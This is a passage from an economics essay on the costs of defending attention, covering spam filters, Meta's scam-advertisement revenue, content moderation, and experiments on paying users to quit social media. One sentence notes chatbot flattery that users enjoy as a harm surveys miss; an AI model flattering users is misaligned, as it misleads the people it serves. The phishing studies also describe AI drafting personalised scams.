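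If a sender must solve a one-second puzzle for each message, one computer can send at most 86,400 messages a day. That would slow a spammer who used his own machine, but the Rustock botnet's million infected computers could have solved 86 billion puzzles a day, nearly three times as many as they needed to send their spam. A charity with one computer and 500,000 newsletter subscribers would need almost six days to send one issue. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated in 2004 that puzzles hard enough to stop spammers would also stop a significant number of legitimate senders.

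Refundable bonds use money instead. A sender puts up a few cents, which the recipient can keep if the message is unwelcome. Friends would get their money back, but a spammer would lose the bond on millions of messages.

Rao and Reiley were lukewarm about email bonds because email has no link to any payment system, and creating one would give criminals something new to steal. A thief who took over someone's account could send 5,000 messages, each with a 5-cent bond, to addresses he controlled and keep $250 of the victim's money. The first provider to demand bonds would also have cut its customers off from nearly everyone they knew.

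In 2006 AOL and Yahoo began working with Goodmail, whose voluntary scheme charged approved senders up to a cent per message to bypass the spam filters. Campaign groups called it an email tax and warned that providers would neglect the free service. Goodmail closed in 2011. Most legitimate senders could already reach inboxes without paying, and spammers would not volunteer to pay.

### The bulk-sender rules of 2024

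Google and Yahoo also put some of the burden on senders. Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to authenticate them to prove they come from the web domain they claim. Marketing messages must include a one-click unsubscribe link, and senders must honor unsubscribe requests within two days. Yahoo adopted similar requirements, and Microsoft followed in 2025 for its consumer email service. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

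Gmail also requires senders to keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.3 percent. A shop that emails 10,000 people reaches that limit if 30 of them report it. If only 6 percent of people ever report spam, as at Yahoo around 2010, about 600 of the recipients would ever do so, and the shop reaches the limit when 5 percent of those 600 report it.

The rules penalize senders for annoying people, though they do not charge them money. They work because a few companies control so many inboxes that no serious marketer can do without them. This concentration, which Rao and Reiley had worried about, let the companies act without any new law. It also lets them decide, with little outside scrutiny, which senders to trust. Authentication shows only where a message comes from, and a fraudster can authenticate a domain he bought that morning.

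### Spam written by AI

Researchers at Columbia University and Barracuda, an email security company, estimated that AI had written 51 percent of the spam that Barracuda caught in April 2025. The share was 14 percent for emails that impersonate a boss or supplier to get a payment. They trained their detector on presumably human-written messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The AI messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human-written ones. These figures exclude spam that Barracuda missed.

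A small experiment suggests why fraudsters might want AI's help. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people. Of those who got a message that AI had researched and written for them personally, 54 percent clicked on the link, the same share as for messages written by human experts. Only 12 percent of those who got ordinary phishing emails clicked.

Suppose a fraudster sends personalized messages and one recipient in 500 sends him $1,000, so each message brings in $2 on average. If he pays someone $5 to research and write each one, he loses money unless he writes only to rich targets. If software does it for 5 cents, he can profitably write to nearly everyone. Messages that all differ are also harder for a filter to match with earlier reports, although it can still check where a message comes from and what it asks for.

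Filters have improved too. In 2023 Google said a new method of processing text that handles deliberate misspellings better had raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent while using much less computing power.

Email providers have paid for most of the defense against spam, because people leave a service with a bad filter, and they have recovered the money through advertising and subscriptions. Spamhaus and other blocklist operators supplied shared detection, and companies such as Microsoft and Pfizer paid to fight spammers who damaged their products or brands. Since 2024, bulk senders have also borne some of the cost. The filters do little for people whose genuine messages end up in a stranger's junk folder, or for small organizations that run their own mail servers. They also do not block the advertisements that Gmail sells among its users' messages.

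## Content moderation, 2004 to 2026

Content moderation means deciding which posts and advertisements on a platform stay up, come down or reach fewer people. Facebook opened in 2004 and at first left the job to a few employees. In 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would spend 5 percent of its revenue, or $3.7 billion, on moderation, according to Liu, Yildirim and Zhang's *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (2022). Facebook then had about 2.5 billion monthly users, so the planned spending was about $1.50 per user, roughly fifteen times what Yahoo had spent per user to defend email.

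American law required little of this spending. Since 1996, Section 230 has protected websites from most liability for what their users post, whether or not they moderate it. Platforms moderate mainly because users and advertisers dislike a feed full of abuse.

But platforms have a conflict of interest that email companies mostly lack. Spam earns an email provider nothing, while an insulting post can keep people reading and replying as the platform sells advertisements alongside it. Zuckerberg observed in 2018 that wherever a platform draws the line on what it allows, posts get more engagement as they approach it, even when people say afterward that they disliked them. The conflict is stronger with fraudulent advertisements, because the fraudster pays the platform to show them.

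### Moderation under advertising and under subscription

Liu and colleagues modeled a platform that moderates only to make money. Each person has a score, *x*, from 0 to 1, for how extreme their posts are. People with higher scores enjoy posting more. Everyone enjoys reading, but posts more extreme than their own spoil it. If the platform removes everything above a cutoff, *y*, a person with a score below *y* gets

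*U(x) = αx + v − (the sum of the scores, from x up to y, of the more extreme posts)*

where *α* is the strength of the pleasure of posting and *v* is the pleasure of reading a feed with nothing offensive in it. People join if the total is at least zero, and those whose posts the platform always removes leave.

Suppose *v* is 0.32 and *α* is 0.2. Without moderation, the mildest 43 percent of people stay away and the other 57 percent join. A platform that earns the same advertising revenue from every user wants as many users as possible, so its best cutoff is the square root of 2*v*, or 0.8. At that cutoff, the most extreme 20 percent leave and everyone else joins.

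A subscription platform's revenue also depends on how much each person will pay. Its best cutoff is 0.46, so it removes the posts of more than half the population and charges the rest for a much more pleasant feed. But if *α* rises to 0.7, it does better by removing nothing and charging the people who most enjoy posting, while the advertising platform still removes the top 20 percent. Advertising therefore makes a platform more likely to moderate, but less likely to do so strictly.

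The model also gives reason to doubt that better technology will solve the problem. An imperfect filter lets some extreme users stay, and they see advertisements like anyone else. An advertising platform can therefore lose users when its filter improves, while a subscription platform always gains because it can charge for the improvement.

In an earlier draft, *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021) compared the written policies of 103 platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied on subscriptions. Platforms that relied on advertising tended to have looser rules. This fits the model, but a written policy is weak evidence of what a platform removes.

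The model assumes that advertisers do not mind what appears near their messages, and that a user is worth the same to the platform whether she stays for one minute or an hour. The first assumption makes platforms look laxer than they are, and the second makes them look stricter, since posts that upset people may also keep them there longer.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

A field experiment tested that last possibility without needing the platforms' permission. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded what they saw for two weeks, then began to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of the participants. Software estimated the share of human raters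 who would call each text toxic, and the extension hid anything above 0.3, usually within half a second and without leaving a gap.

Over six weeks the extension hid 7 percent of what the treated group would have seen. The group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9 percent, and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there and 6 percent fewer on Twitter. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand views, the 2.3 ad views Facebook lost per person each day were worth about 1.5 cents, or $5.60 a year. If 100 million people reacted the same way, Facebook would lose more than half a billion dollars a year.

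The treated group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 similar sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that cleans up its feed may therefore send some of its users to rivals that have not. The treated group's own posts also became less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter, which benefited their readers without those readers needing the extension.

A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests that people can use a site less without liking it less, contrary to the usual economic inference. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, but there were signs that they wanted more money to read further hateful posts. Profanity without hatred had no such effect. People can evidently be drawn to something they would pay to avoid, so time spent is a poor measure of what they want.

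Desktop users who agree to install a research extension are unusual, and two later trials on a live platform found no such trade-off. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports the trials, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbors. The first filter acted only after somebody reported a comment, and cut views of offensive comments by 12 percent. The second scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and cut views of offensive ones by 95 percent. Neither filter significantly changed how often people visited, how many advertisements they saw or what they posted.

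Those samples were large enough to detect effects less than half the size of the one in the browser experiment. But Nextdoor had much less to hide, since before the first trial its users saw about two offensive comments a month among more than 300. Nextdoor's second filter also used a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.3, and its members post under their real names. Together, the studies suggest that a platform loses little by removing the worst material, and starts losing more when it targets the larger volume of merely hostile posts.

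It is also uncertain whether hiding those posts protects anybody. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse among those whose extension hid toxic posts, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same number of posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness is the most likely explanation, since the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from big accounts. The finding needs replication, but it weakens the assumption that a platform always harms readers by failing to remove hostile posts.

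### Scam advertisements at Meta

The case for removing fraud is simpler, because almost nobody wants to be defrauded. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 percent of its revenue that year, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, banned products and the like. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories.

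Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance that they were fraudsters. It let other suspects keep advertising but charged them more to win an auction. These "penalty bids" reduced the number of scam advertisements and raised the price of those that remained, which offset some of the lost sales. Large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. People who clicked on one scam advertisement were likely to see more, because Meta's ad personalization system treated the click as a sign of interest.

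According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. If the 10.1 percent estimate still held, that limit was about 1.5 percent of the roughly $9 billion Meta took in from prohibited advertisements over those six months. The limit also had to cover revenue lost from honest advertisers whom Meta blocked by mistake. It may have been looser than this suggests if it counted only net losses, because another advertiser fills the slot when Meta removes a scam.

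Meta also compared the revenue with the likely penalties. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, but took in $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. According to a document from November 2024, its leaders had decided to act only when regulatory action was imminent. It aimed to cut the share of revenue from prohibited advertisements to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

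Suppose Meta's software estimates a 50 percent chance that an advertiser is a fraudster. He spends $10,000 a month on ads, and if he is a fraudster, he takes $30,000 from users. Banning him costs Meta up to $10,000. If Meta had to refund the victims, keeping him would cost it an expected $15,000, so it would ban him and any similar advertiser with more than a one in three chance of fraud. Without that duty, it can wait until it is 95 percent sure. One internal analysis put the cost of proposals to make Meta liable for scam losses in Europe and Britain at up to $9.3 billion, according to Carrier Management (2025).

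The documents also show that Meta protected celebrities and major brands before ordinary users, who had less influence. In 2022 it treated scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams could upset public figures and advertisers. In 2023 users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudulent messages, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of them.

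In a second story, from December 2025, Horwitz and Engen Tham reported Meta's estimate that 19 percent of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. After a "follow-up from Zuck", in the words of one document, Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view, and that the 10.1 percent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. He said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that Meta does not wait for regulators before acting, and that the Chinese team was always temporary. He said penalty bids had slightly reduced revenue as well as scams in Meta's tests. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58 percent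 in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

Some of this is persuasive, since a company that cared only about money would not have set reduction targets or accepted lower revenue from penalty bids. But according to The Media Leader, a Meta executive named Amin later put "real scams" at perhaps 3 to 4 percent of 2024 revenue. That is $5 billion to $7 billion, more than the $3.7 billion Zuckerberg had promised for all moderation in 2019.

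A cheaper remedy is to verify advertisers' identities. Google has verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers. SiliconANGLE's *Reuters' investigation claims Meta tried to deceive regulators over fake ads* (2026) reports that Meta resisted verifying advertisers everywhere because it feared losing revenue. Amin said that verified advertisers supplied 55 percent of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 and 70 percent in 2025, and that the company hoped to reach 90 percent in 2026.

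Public officials have since sued Meta, beginning with the US Virgin Islands in December 2025, whose complaint repeatedly cites the November story (Reuters' *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025)). Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026. It alleges that fraudulent advertisements also drive up auction prices for honest small businesses, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel files landmark civil prosecution* (2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. The state is seeking penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the advertisements and a court-appointed monitor.

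Rhode Island also alleges that Meta's AI tools helped make some of the advertisements, which could matter because Section 230 does not cover content that a platform creates itself. Private plaintiffs have had less success. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a case over fraudulent property advertisements (MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026)). A California judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the claims (Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In September Meta argued in another case that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)).

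### Volunteer moderators

Some platforms get much of their moderation for free. Unpaid users run nearly all of Reddit's thousands of discussion groups. They write the rules, remove posts and ban people. In 2022, Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor used moderators' private activity logs to estimate that this work took at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, roughly what American companies paid for similar work, that time is worth $3.4 million a year, or about 3 percent of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

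The true value of moderators' work is probably far higher, because the logs record actions such as removing a post but not the time moderators spend reading, arguing and writing rules. Reddit said more than 60,000 moderators were active on an average day in December 2023. If they worked only 466 hours a day in total, each would average 28 seconds. If they averaged half an hour instead, their work would be worth about $220 million a year, more than a quarter of Reddit's 2023 revenue.

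Reddit's moderators do the work because they care about their group's subject or enjoy running the group, and they get a more pleasant place to talk. Their interests are closer to readers' interests than the company's are, since they earn nothing from advertising. But they have little power over the company. In June 2023 thousands of groups closed for two days or more to protest new fees that would shut down apps many moderators relied on. Reddit kept the fees and told moderators who kept their groups closed that it could replace them.

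Paid moderators also bear some of the burden. The Verge reported in 2019 that people who reviewed posts for Facebook through a contractor in Arizona earned $28,800 a year, and that some developed symptoms of trauma from watching violent videos. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle claims by more than 10,000 current and former American moderators.

### Fact-checkers and Community Notes

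After the 2016 American election, Facebook began paying independent news and fact-checking organizations to assess stories circulating on its platform. If they rated a story false, Facebook labeled it and showed it to fewer people. The company said in 2022 that it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking since 2016. That averages about $17 million a year, a small fraction of a percent of its revenue. Google and YouTube gave $13.2 million to a fund for fact-checkers around the world in 2022. Although these sums were small for the platforms, many of the recipients came to depend on them.

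That dependence mattered in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced Meta would end the program in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, a charge they rejected. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, X's system in which users write corrections and other users rate them.

The software that selects notes for publication estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and favors notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful, so a simple majority is not enough. If 90 raters on one side of politics like a note and 10 on the other side reject it, the software attributes the 90 percent support to politics and does not publish the note. A note that 35 out of 50 people on each side find helpful has only 70 percent support but a much better chance of being published.

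A 2025 study by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts on X fell by almost half after a note appeared, compared with similar posts without one. But many notes arrive after most people have seen the post, and the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90 percent of submitted notes were never published. Agreement across political lines is hardest to reach on the most divisive subjects.

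In the United States, Meta moved fact-checking from paid professionals to volunteers, though at first it kept paying fact-checkers in other countries. The savings were trivial for Meta, so cost is unlikely to have been the reason. The decision shows how easily a platform can withdraw a defense it funds voluntarily when the politics change.

### Illegal images, trusted flaggers and copyright

Shared funding has been steadier for blocking images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere and unwanted by any mainstream platform. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, was founded in 1996, when London's police warned internet providers that they could be prosecuted for carrying such images. Providers and platforms pay most of its costs through membership fees that rise with a company's size. When its analysts confirm that an image is illegal, they add a digital fingerprint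 of it to a list, which members' software uses to block matching copies. Members avoid repeating one another's work, as antivirus companies do by sharing samples.

In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children does similar work, largely with federal money. American companies must report the illegal images they find but do not have to look for them. In 2023 Facebook made 17.8 million reports and Apple made 267. Part of the gap is due to their different services, but Apple had also dropped a plan to scan its customers' photos after privacy groups objected. Fingerprints of known images cannot match newly made ones, and companies cannot check messages that only the sender and recipient can read.

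The EU's Digital Services Act created another kind of shared detection. National regulators can approve expert organizations as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. The flaggers must be independent of the platforms, and the law gives them no money, so others have to fund the work. REspect!, Germany's first trusted flagger, approved in 2024, relied on public funding. Critics called it state censorship, although flaggers can only report posts and the platforms decide what to do. One of Finland's first trusted flaggers was an anti-piracy center that represents copyright owners.

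Copyright owners can afford to look for violations because they have legal rights they can sue over. The media company Viacom sued YouTube for more than $1 billion in 2007, and the same year YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with files that owners supply. YouTube has said it spent more than $100 million on the system. An owner whose song appears in someone else's video can block the video or take its advertising revenue. This is the clearest support in content moderation for Ginis and Klein's argument about ownership.

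### Fees for regulators

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission also charges the largest platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them, which it divides according to their number of users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit for the previous year. A company with a profit of €20 billion therefore pays at most €10 million, and one that made a loss pays nothing. The Commission sought about €45 million for the first year.

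Meta objected that loss-making companies could have many users and pay nothing, leaving others to cover their share. It expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Meta and TikTok each challenged their first fee in the EU's General Court, and on September 10, 2025, they won on a procedural point. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions billing each company. The court ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a separate type of legislation.

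Winning did not immediately save the companies any money. The court found no error in their obligation to pay, and it kept the fee decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could redo them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee*, 2025). The losing side had two months and ten days to appeal. Without an appeal, the deadline for redoing the decisions would have fallen in November 2026. TikTok said it would follow the new legislation closely, and the Commission described the correction as purely formal.

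Britain charges platforms based on their revenue. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, recovers its costs from services with worldwide revenue of at least £250 million, unless they earn less than £10 million in Britain. Ofcom expected to charge between 0.02 and 0.03 percent of that worldwide revenue, so a platform with £1 billion would pay £200,000 to £300,000 a year. Companies that make a loss still have to pay, which avoids the problem Meta complained about with the European Union's fee.

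Both fees fund regulators without taxpayer money, much as light dues funded Trinity House. But neither depends on how much harm a platform does. A platform that removed every scam advertisement would pay the same rate as one that removed none, so the incentive to improve has to come from fines.

Platforms have paid for most content moderation because they feared losing users and advertisers, and sometimes because they feared legal penalties. Volunteers did much of the rest because they cared about their communities, while governments, charities and copyright owners paid for some detection. These arrangements left people exposed to scam advertisements from advertisers whom Meta suspected of fraud but was less than 95 percent sure about, and to misleading posts that raters could not agree on. They also did little for people who spent time on posts that were legal and popular but unpleasant.

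## What users would pay to protect their attention: experiments from 2018 to 2025

Users can defend themselves against much of what platforms leave up by closing the app, setting a time limit or blocking advertisements. Most do little of this, perhaps because they undervalue the protection, or because it does one person little good while everyone she knows keeps using the platforms as before. Information or a push could help with the first problem, but for the second, someone would have to organize a group. Since 2018 economists have run several experiments that help distinguish the two explanations.

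In most of these experiments, researchers ask a user for the smallest payment she would accept to give up a service for about a month. They then draw an offer at random. If it is at least as high as her figure, she receives the offered amount and has to give up the service. If it is lower, she keeps the service and receives nothing. Under this rule, she does best by giving her true figure. Suppose a month of Instagram is worth $40 to her. If she says $70 and the draw is $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $20 better off. If she says $20 and the draw is $30, she has to give it up for $10 less than it is worth to her.

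### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users through ads on the site before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user wanted $100 to deactivate their account for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose some of the 61 percent who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

Leaving Facebook freed an average of about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarized views. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile. Several weeks after the payments ended, they reported using the Facebook app 22 percent less than the comparison group and put a lower value on Facebook than before.

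People who had demanded up to $102 to give up Facebook were therefore slightly happier without it, which suggests that some of them had overestimated what they would miss. Later experiments found smaller gains. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. The comparison groups also left for the first of those weeks, which may have narrowed the gap a little.

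### Limits people set for themselves

Someone can also know that she scrolls too much and do it anyway. Economists say she has a self-control problem if she uses social media more today than she would have chosen in advance. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much social media use comes from self-control problems. In 2020 they had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

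A randomly chosen group could use the app to set daily limits. Changes took effect only the next day, so someone who ran out of Instagram time usually could not give herself more that day, unlike with the limits built into most phones. Limits were optional, but 78 percent of the group set one that restricted their use. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the apps than the others, a 16 percent reduction.

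Another group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during that time, and 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. Evidently the apps are habit-forming, and this makes lapses of self-control more harmful, because an extra half hour tonight makes scrolling more appealing tomorrow. A model that includes both effects implies that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. The experiment measured 22 of those minutes, and the other 26 depend on the model's assumptions about how habits build up and fade.

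The participants understood their weakness fairly well. They underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. They also correctly predicted that cutting back would have lasting effects, but they hardly acted on this. Those who knew three weeks ahead that they would be paid to use the apps less had a reason to start early, since that would make the later cut easier. Their early reduction was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

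On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. The limits saved them 7.7 hours, so they would pay about 55 cents per hour saved. This shows real but modest demand for self-protection. The study may overstate demand among the wider public, because its surveys guided participants to choose a limit that matched their own ideal, and it recruited them through ads on Facebook and Instagram.

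### Leaving alone and leaving together

Time limits help users resist temptation, but they don't change what other people use. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied that problem in the summer of 2023 with students from 365 American universities. The main sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who answered three versions of the question.

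On average, students would need to be paid $55 to deactivate their own TikTok accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the app, and $47 to do the same on Instagram. Ninety-two percent of TikTok users wanted some payment. By the usual reasoning, the apps are worth a lot to their users.

The second version asked the same question, but after the researchers had offered all the other participating students at her university money to leave. The averages fell to $39 and $37, because an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it.

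Finally, each student chose between leaving things as they were and having every participating student, including her, deactivate. The researchers would pay the others whatever they required to do so, so she did not have to worry about harming them. In this case, the average TikTok user would pay $24 to have everyone deactivate, and the average Instagram user would pay $6. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

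The TikTok averages show why so few people leave. The average user would pay $24 for a campus where no student uses TikTok. Leaving by herself would make her $55 worse off than she is now, and $79 worse off than on a campus without TikTok. If the others left and she stayed, she would be $39 better off than if she left as well.

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
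| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

Each user is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, so they all use it and end up at minus $24 when they could have had zero. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each act sensibly and both end up worse off.

A personal filter only moves a user from the top row of the table to the bottom one. In the economists' models of shared defense, a person benefits from a filter, but by less than it costs. Here even a free filter leaves her worse off, and a company that offered to block TikTok would have to pay the average user $55 to accept. Yet the average user would pay $24 for a month in which everyone left TikTok.

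A pledge to quit would also be hard to keep, since the average student gains $39 by breaking it while the others keep it. That may be because students like being among the few who still know what is going on, or because they mostly want entertainment, which doesn't depend on classmates. Still, an agreement would help some people. Only 8 percent of TikTok users would quit on their own without being paid, but about 28 percent would once the others had been asked to leave.

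Students who did not use TikTok would pay even more to be rid of it, an average of $65. Self-protection tools can't help them, because they have no feed to filter or account to close. The average for Instagram was $39, but it comes from only 25 people.

Fear of missing out was the most common reason that users gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist. Among these users, 76 percent mentioned it for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok. Addiction came up in 33 percent of the TikTok answers and 11 percent of the Instagram ones, so the two problems overlap. When students answered the same questions about map apps, only 5 percent would rather have lived in a world without them, so the students were not just expressing a dislike of phones or large technology companies.

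A platform can profit from the trap by making life worse for people who stay away. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) note that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts. Some of the researchers have founded Nomo, a company that works with retailers and other businesses to encourage groups of people to take breaks together. This gives a private firm a reason to pay for collective defense and the founders a commercial interest in it. The researchers say it is an open question whether many people will take part.

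### How strong is the evidence for a trap?

The researchers told students that the joint break would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up. No university reached that threshold, so the break never took place. The researchers acknowledge that their wording came close to deception. Students on average put the chance of the break happening at 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely were no less willing to pay for it, so disbelief probably does not explain the result.

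The samples are a bigger concern. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who refuse to consider leaving probably like the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57 percent of those who took part. The case is also much weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. The median Instagram user would have had to be paid about $10 to accept the joint break, so the average of minus $6 comes from a minority who strongly dislike the app.

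The students also ranked three outcomes. About a third of TikTok users chose as their favorite the one in which only they left, which they could have done at any time. Some may lack self-control, and some may have given an answer that sounded good because nothing was at stake.

These results are also in some tension with the Facebook experiments. Students expected to lose a lot by leaving on their own, while people who left Facebook on their own felt slightly better on average. Facebook in 2018 and TikTok in 2023 are different products with different users, but students may well exaggerate how left out they would feel. If so, the trap would partly weaken once people tried a break. Bursztyn and colleagues allow for this possibility. Their experiment measured what students expected, so it cannot show how they would have felt after four weeks.

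### Facebook without advertisements

In 2013 Facebook began keeping ads out of the news feeds of a random 0.5 percent of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this to test whether ads make Facebook worth less to the people who see them. In spring 2022 they offered each of 53,083 users in 13 countries a single amount, between $5 and $100, to stop using Facebook for a month.

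The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95, and the median user with them wanted $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The experiment had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of $3.18 or more, so any loss to the typical user is probably smaller than that.

At the time, Facebook earned an average of $16.10 a month per user in the United States and Canada, and $5.12 in Europe. If the typical user would pay only about a dollar to remove ads, few people would pay more for their own feed than advertisers do. This may be the most discouraging result here for anyone who hopes users will fund their own defense.

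The study is weaker evidence that advertising does no harm. A loss of $1 a month is too small for the study to detect, but across a billion users it would come to $12 billion a year. The median also does not reflect losses that fall on a few people. If one user in a thousand lost $1,000 a month to a scam advertisement, the average loss would be $1 a month, but the median would not change.

The same ranking software chose both groups' other posts, so the study did not measure any harm that the feed itself may do. Users with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook. They may have found the ads annoying, followed them to other sites, or seen them in place of more absorbing posts. The experiment with toxic posts had already suggested that time spent is a poor guide to what people want.

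Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, and another had worked there during the research. Meta's involvement made the study possible, since no outsider could have hidden the advertisements for nine years. The researchers checked whether people who hated advertising had already quit Facebook and so never got the survey. They found that users in the two groups had been on Facebook for almost the same time, a median of more than 11 years.

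### Harms that a price leaves out

Estimates of the dollar value of the same service vary a lot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four estimates of what the median American would want to be paid to go a month without Facebook, from $48 to $100. Differences between groups within one study are more reliable, because errors in the method affect both groups.

People also do not always do what they say they will. In the advertising study, the researchers emailed 381 users who had agreed to leave Facebook for a given sum and offered them that sum. Only 170 accepted, and 113 stayed away for the full month. Some of those who didn't accept probably never saw the email, but others may have found that they valued Facebook more than they had thought.

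Ginis and Klein's detection gap is a more basic limit. A man whose feed has gradually convinced him that his neighbors are dangerous may ask for as much money to give it up as before, or more. The Facebook experiments partly avoid this problem because they also measured news knowledge and political views before and after, but four to six weeks is a short time to see a belief change.

None of these experiments covers AI chatbots. A YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *It's not just you* found that 42 percent of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, as would 55 percent of those aged 18 to 24. People can want AI gone for reasons unrelated to their own attention, such as their jobs or new data centers, so the poll may not reflect the same trap the students were in. The respondents also had no money at stake, and in the student study, stated preferences did not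 match willingness to pay. Among TikTok users, 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it, while 60 percent were willing to pay for a joint break. For Instagram, the figures were 57 percent and 46 percent.

Asking how much people would need to be paid to give up a chatbot for a month would not settle the matter either, since nearly all the TikTok users wanted money to leave. The experiment with students could be adapted to ask a class or an office whether its members would rather all stop using chatbots. Fear of missing out might matter less because most chatbot conversations are private, but people could fear falling behind instead.

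Neither question would pick up harm from flattery that users enjoy.

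## AI optimization of attention, 2022 to 2026: who absorbs the new costs

A message tailored to one reader used to take longer to write than to read, which limited how many each person received. AI can now write one for a few cents, for honest senders and phishing scammers alike, but reading it takes as long as before.

Suppose a software project pays $500 for each security flaw reported. A report that takes a person four hours at $25 an hour costs $100, so it is worth sending only if it has at least a one in five chance of earning the reward. If AI drafts the report for 50 cents, one chance in 1,000 is enough. A maintainer who needs an hour to check each report could then spend 1,000 hours finding one real flaw.

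### Bug reports to curl

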